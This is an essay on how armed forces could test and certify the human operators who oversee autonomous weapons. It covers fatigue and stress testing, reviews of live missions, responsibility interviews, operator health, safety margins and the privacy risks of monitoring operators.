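Fatigue is one of the easier conditions to add, because researchers can test operators at the end of real shifts. They could test the same people after two days off and after a third consecutive night shift, using different cases of equal difficulty. Half the operators would do the tired session first, so that practice didn't distort the comparison. The difference between the two sessions would show how many more wrongful attacks operators fail to stop because of the schedule.

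The session would take up staff time in units that may already be short of people. It would also keep exhausted operators awake for another hour before they go home, possibly by car. The armed force should at least count the session as work and pay for a taxi.

Stress is hard to reproduce in a simulator. Testers can add alarms, radio traffic, a shorter deadline or an officer who keeps asking why nothing has happened. To find out whether these cause stress similar to that of a real mission, testers would first have to measure operators' bodily responses and mistakes on many real shifts. That would require sensors, security clearances and probably months of work.

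A useful stressor should change crews' behavior in the simulator the way real pressure does, whether or not it raises their heart rates by the same amount. For example, if real crews tend to stop checking a second camera when a commander hurries them, the stressor should make crews in the simulator stop checking it too. Testers should also keep these sessions separate from stress exposure training, because an instructor who helps people cope with pressure could inflate their test scores.

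Consent is a problem even if the testers don't deceive anyone about causing serious harm. Junior operators may not feel free to refuse an unpleasant experiment that their commander wants. Someone outside the operators' chain of command should recruit them and let them leave without giving a reason.

### Learning from live missions

Reviewing live missions would test human oversight under real stakes, which simulators lack. Reviewers could use recordings, as investigators did after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, to see what was on the operator's screen, how long the operator had to examine it and what the operator decided. Armed forces could review a random sample of missions, including uneventful ones, without waiting for a disaster.

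Recordings of live operations often don't show whether the operator made the right decision. After a strike, nobody may find out who died, and if the operator stops an attack, nobody may learn whether the person on the screen was a lawful target. If operators let 20 wrongful attacks through in a year and investigators later identify five, the official failure rate will be a quarter of the true one. These recordings are therefore better evidence about speed and workload than about accuracy.

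Reviewing them would also be expensive, and the reviewers would have to watch people die. Devitt suggests that logs of autonomous systems could skip uneventful periods and draw attention to changes. This would save reviewers time, but a study of fatigue would also need the uneventful hours, because they may explain why someone missed the next event.

The Pentagon may not be ready for this kind of follow-up. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so officials may not have needed to know yet. But the group that helps teach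 staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Airports use a method that falls between a simulation and a review of real work. Software adds fictional images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real luggage, and screeners learn afterwards which ones were fictional. An armed force could similarly add fictional mistakes to a real list of proposed targets. Doing this while a weapon is connected would be reckless, because a software fault could turn a fictional target into a real strike, and operators might dismiss a real warning as a test. It might be acceptable for analysts who sort possible targets long before anyone authorises an attack.

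### Asking operators about responsibility

A recording can't show whether an operator felt free to say no. Researchers who study decisions often use the critical decision method, an interview in which someone goes through an incident step by step and answers questions about each choice. Devitt proposes extra questions, called CDM-R probes, for people who work with AI. They ask about three aspects of a decision:

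- **Responsibility:** when the operator felt responsible, when she did not, and how she worked out which person or system was responsible.
- **Agency and autonomy:** for example, "At what decision points did you not feel free to apply your own considerations?"
- **Capability:** whether she had the skills, knowledge and abilities to make the decision, and what made her feel more or less capable.

Devitt recommends using the probes together with tests of situational awareness, which is how well a person understands what is happening. In one test, the researcher pauses a simulation and asks the operator for details, such as where the nearest civilians are. An operator who feels fully responsible but can't answer needs better information, because she may later blame herself for a mistake she had no way to notice. Another operator might answer correctly but feel that the software made the decision,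 and a clearer right to refuse could help her more.

Devitt treats moral engagement as a middle position between disengagement, in which people feel too little responsibility, and moral injury, in which they take on more than their role justifies. She leaves each country to decide how strongly its operators should feel the harm they cause. That is reasonable policy, but until a country decides, researchers can't say whether an interview shows a good or bad result.

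The probes are a proposal, and nobody appears to have shown that operators' answers predict who will stop a wrongful attack or who will suffer afterwards. Interviewers should ask the questions before operators learn how an attack turned out, since bad news could change what they remember feeling. Each interview would take a trained researcher perhaps an hour or two.

The main ethical risk is that a commander or prosecutor could use an honest answer against the person who gave it. "I didn't feel responsible" may be a useful warning about a badly designed system, but it would sound terrible at an inquiry into civilian deaths. Before the interview, researchers should tell operators who can see their answers, including whether they can't keep those answers confidential.

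### Following operators' health

A long-term health study should include operators who leave the job, and record how many attacks each person approved, stopped or later learned were mistaken.

The results would come too late to help decide whether a new weapon is ready, and the software might have changed several times by then. They could still show whether the weapon's operators need shorter shifts or different support. But an armed force shouldn't use its first crews as test subjects unless it tells them about the risks and offers care that doesn't threaten their careers.

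Devitt suggests that AI could reduce operators' exposure to disturbing material, perhaps by assessing the damage after a strike or dividing the footage among several people. This might spare operators some distress, but it could also prevent them from discovering that they had approved a wrongful attack. Someone would have to make sure they still learned from their mistakes.

### Leaving a safety margin

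Designers can leave room for the difference between a simulator and war even though nobody knows how large it is. If nearly all rested operators reach a decision within 12 seconds, the weapon could wait 24. If their accuracy starts to fall at 30 targets an hour, commanders could set the limit at 15. The factor of two is arbitrary in both examples. Engineers can base the safety margin for a bridge on long experience of how structures fail, but armed forces have no comparable records of human oversight.

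A second operator could also catch wrongful attacks that the first misses. Suppose each operator misses 16% of wrongful attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 2.6% of these attacks. But if half of each operator's mistakes come from a faulty display that misleads them both, both will miss about 9%. The second operator would be more useful if she had a separate source of information and decided before hearing her colleague's opinion.

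More staff would cost money, and extra time could lead to deaths. A ship's crew that waits 24 seconds to confirm an incoming missile may not survive. Extra time therefore moves some of the risk from the possible victims of a mistake to the people the weapon defends. Such a delay is much easier to justify when an operator is watching a parked car from a safe distance.

### Are simulators good enough for certification?

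Airline training offers a good argument that simulators are adequate for testing operators. Experienced pilots can qualify on a new type of airliner in a simulator, so their first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers. They don't have to experience a real engine fire first. Weapon operators might seem to need real tests even less, because a simulator can reproduce their screens exactly. It would also be unethical to stage a real wrongful attack as a test.

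This is a strong argument for using simulators, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. Airlines have decades of evidence about how simulator-trained pilots perform in real emergencies, and examiners also observe them on ordinary flights. Nobody has published comparable evidence about supervisors of autonomous weapons. Until such evidence exists, a certificate should state the crew size, shift length and workload tested, and stop applying when a unit goes beyond them.

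Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because soldiers could die in a drone attack while a working defence is still in testing. For this reason, the counter-drone memorandum instructs officials to treat delay as a risk. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a similar emphasis on rapid testing and fielding in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 plan for autonomous weapons.

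The counter-drone memorandum also allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Such approvals could be a sensible compromise for human oversight if renewal depended on evidence from the field, but they would be much less useful if officials renewed them automatically because nobody had reported a problem.

### Is human oversight too weak to rely on?

Some people doubt that any test could make human oversight dependable. The evidence on lapses and automation bias considerably supports this view, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. The new US targeting doctrine says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, Anews reports.

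Tests can show where doubts about human oversight are justified. An operator who stops half of all wrongful attacks is still worth having, but designers shouldn't call the weapon safe just because she is there. They would have to reduce the remaining risk by restricting the weapon's targets, area and operating time. If that isn't enough, the armed force shouldn't use the weapon.

Devitt proposes making more of the decision in advance, when people can think carefully. Her "advance control directive" is based on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would study a weapon in simulations, exercises and trials, then authorise particular actions before deploying it. This would put less pressure on a tired supervisor with ten seconds to respond.

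The medical comparison has a weakness, because patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders would be deciding about strangers who haven't consented. A commander also can't foresee every child who might walk into a street, so someone may still need to stop the attack. A test would be necessary to find out whether that person could.

### Would monitoring punish honest operators?

Monitoring operators' bodies could easily do more harm than good. Pilots who can lose their flying status after a diagnosis already have a reason to hide symptoms, and a heart monitor would give them another worry. A commander might use the data to decide promotions, or treat a calm response to killing as a qualification for the job.

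An Australian workplace safety scorecard that Devitt adapts for military use includes a warning about this kind of misuse. One of its examples is managers using a workflow improvement tool to penalise or fire people. Devitt's military version is a performance measure that unfairly influences promotions, postings and medals. The scorecard's developers also noted that workers may feel obliged to work faster when monitored, which is the opposite of what an operator checking a target should do.

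This objection is largely right about routine monitoring. Heart rate is a poor guide to whether someone has noticed a mistake, so constant surveillance would greatly reduce privacy and provide little useful information. Hours worked, targets per hour and the time available for each decision would often be more informative, and an armed force can collect them without putting sensors on anyone.

Research studies may still need bodily measurements. Participation should be voluntary, and an organisation outside the chain of command should hold the individual results. American aviation offers a useful precedent. NASA runs its confidential reporting system so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator. Commanders could receive combined results for a shift pattern or another group, provided it is large enough to hide each person's identity.

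A researcher who sees an operator falling asleep while supervising a live weapon can't keep that confidential until the annual report. Everyone should agree beforehand that another operator will take over immediately and that the tired one can go home without a mark on her record.
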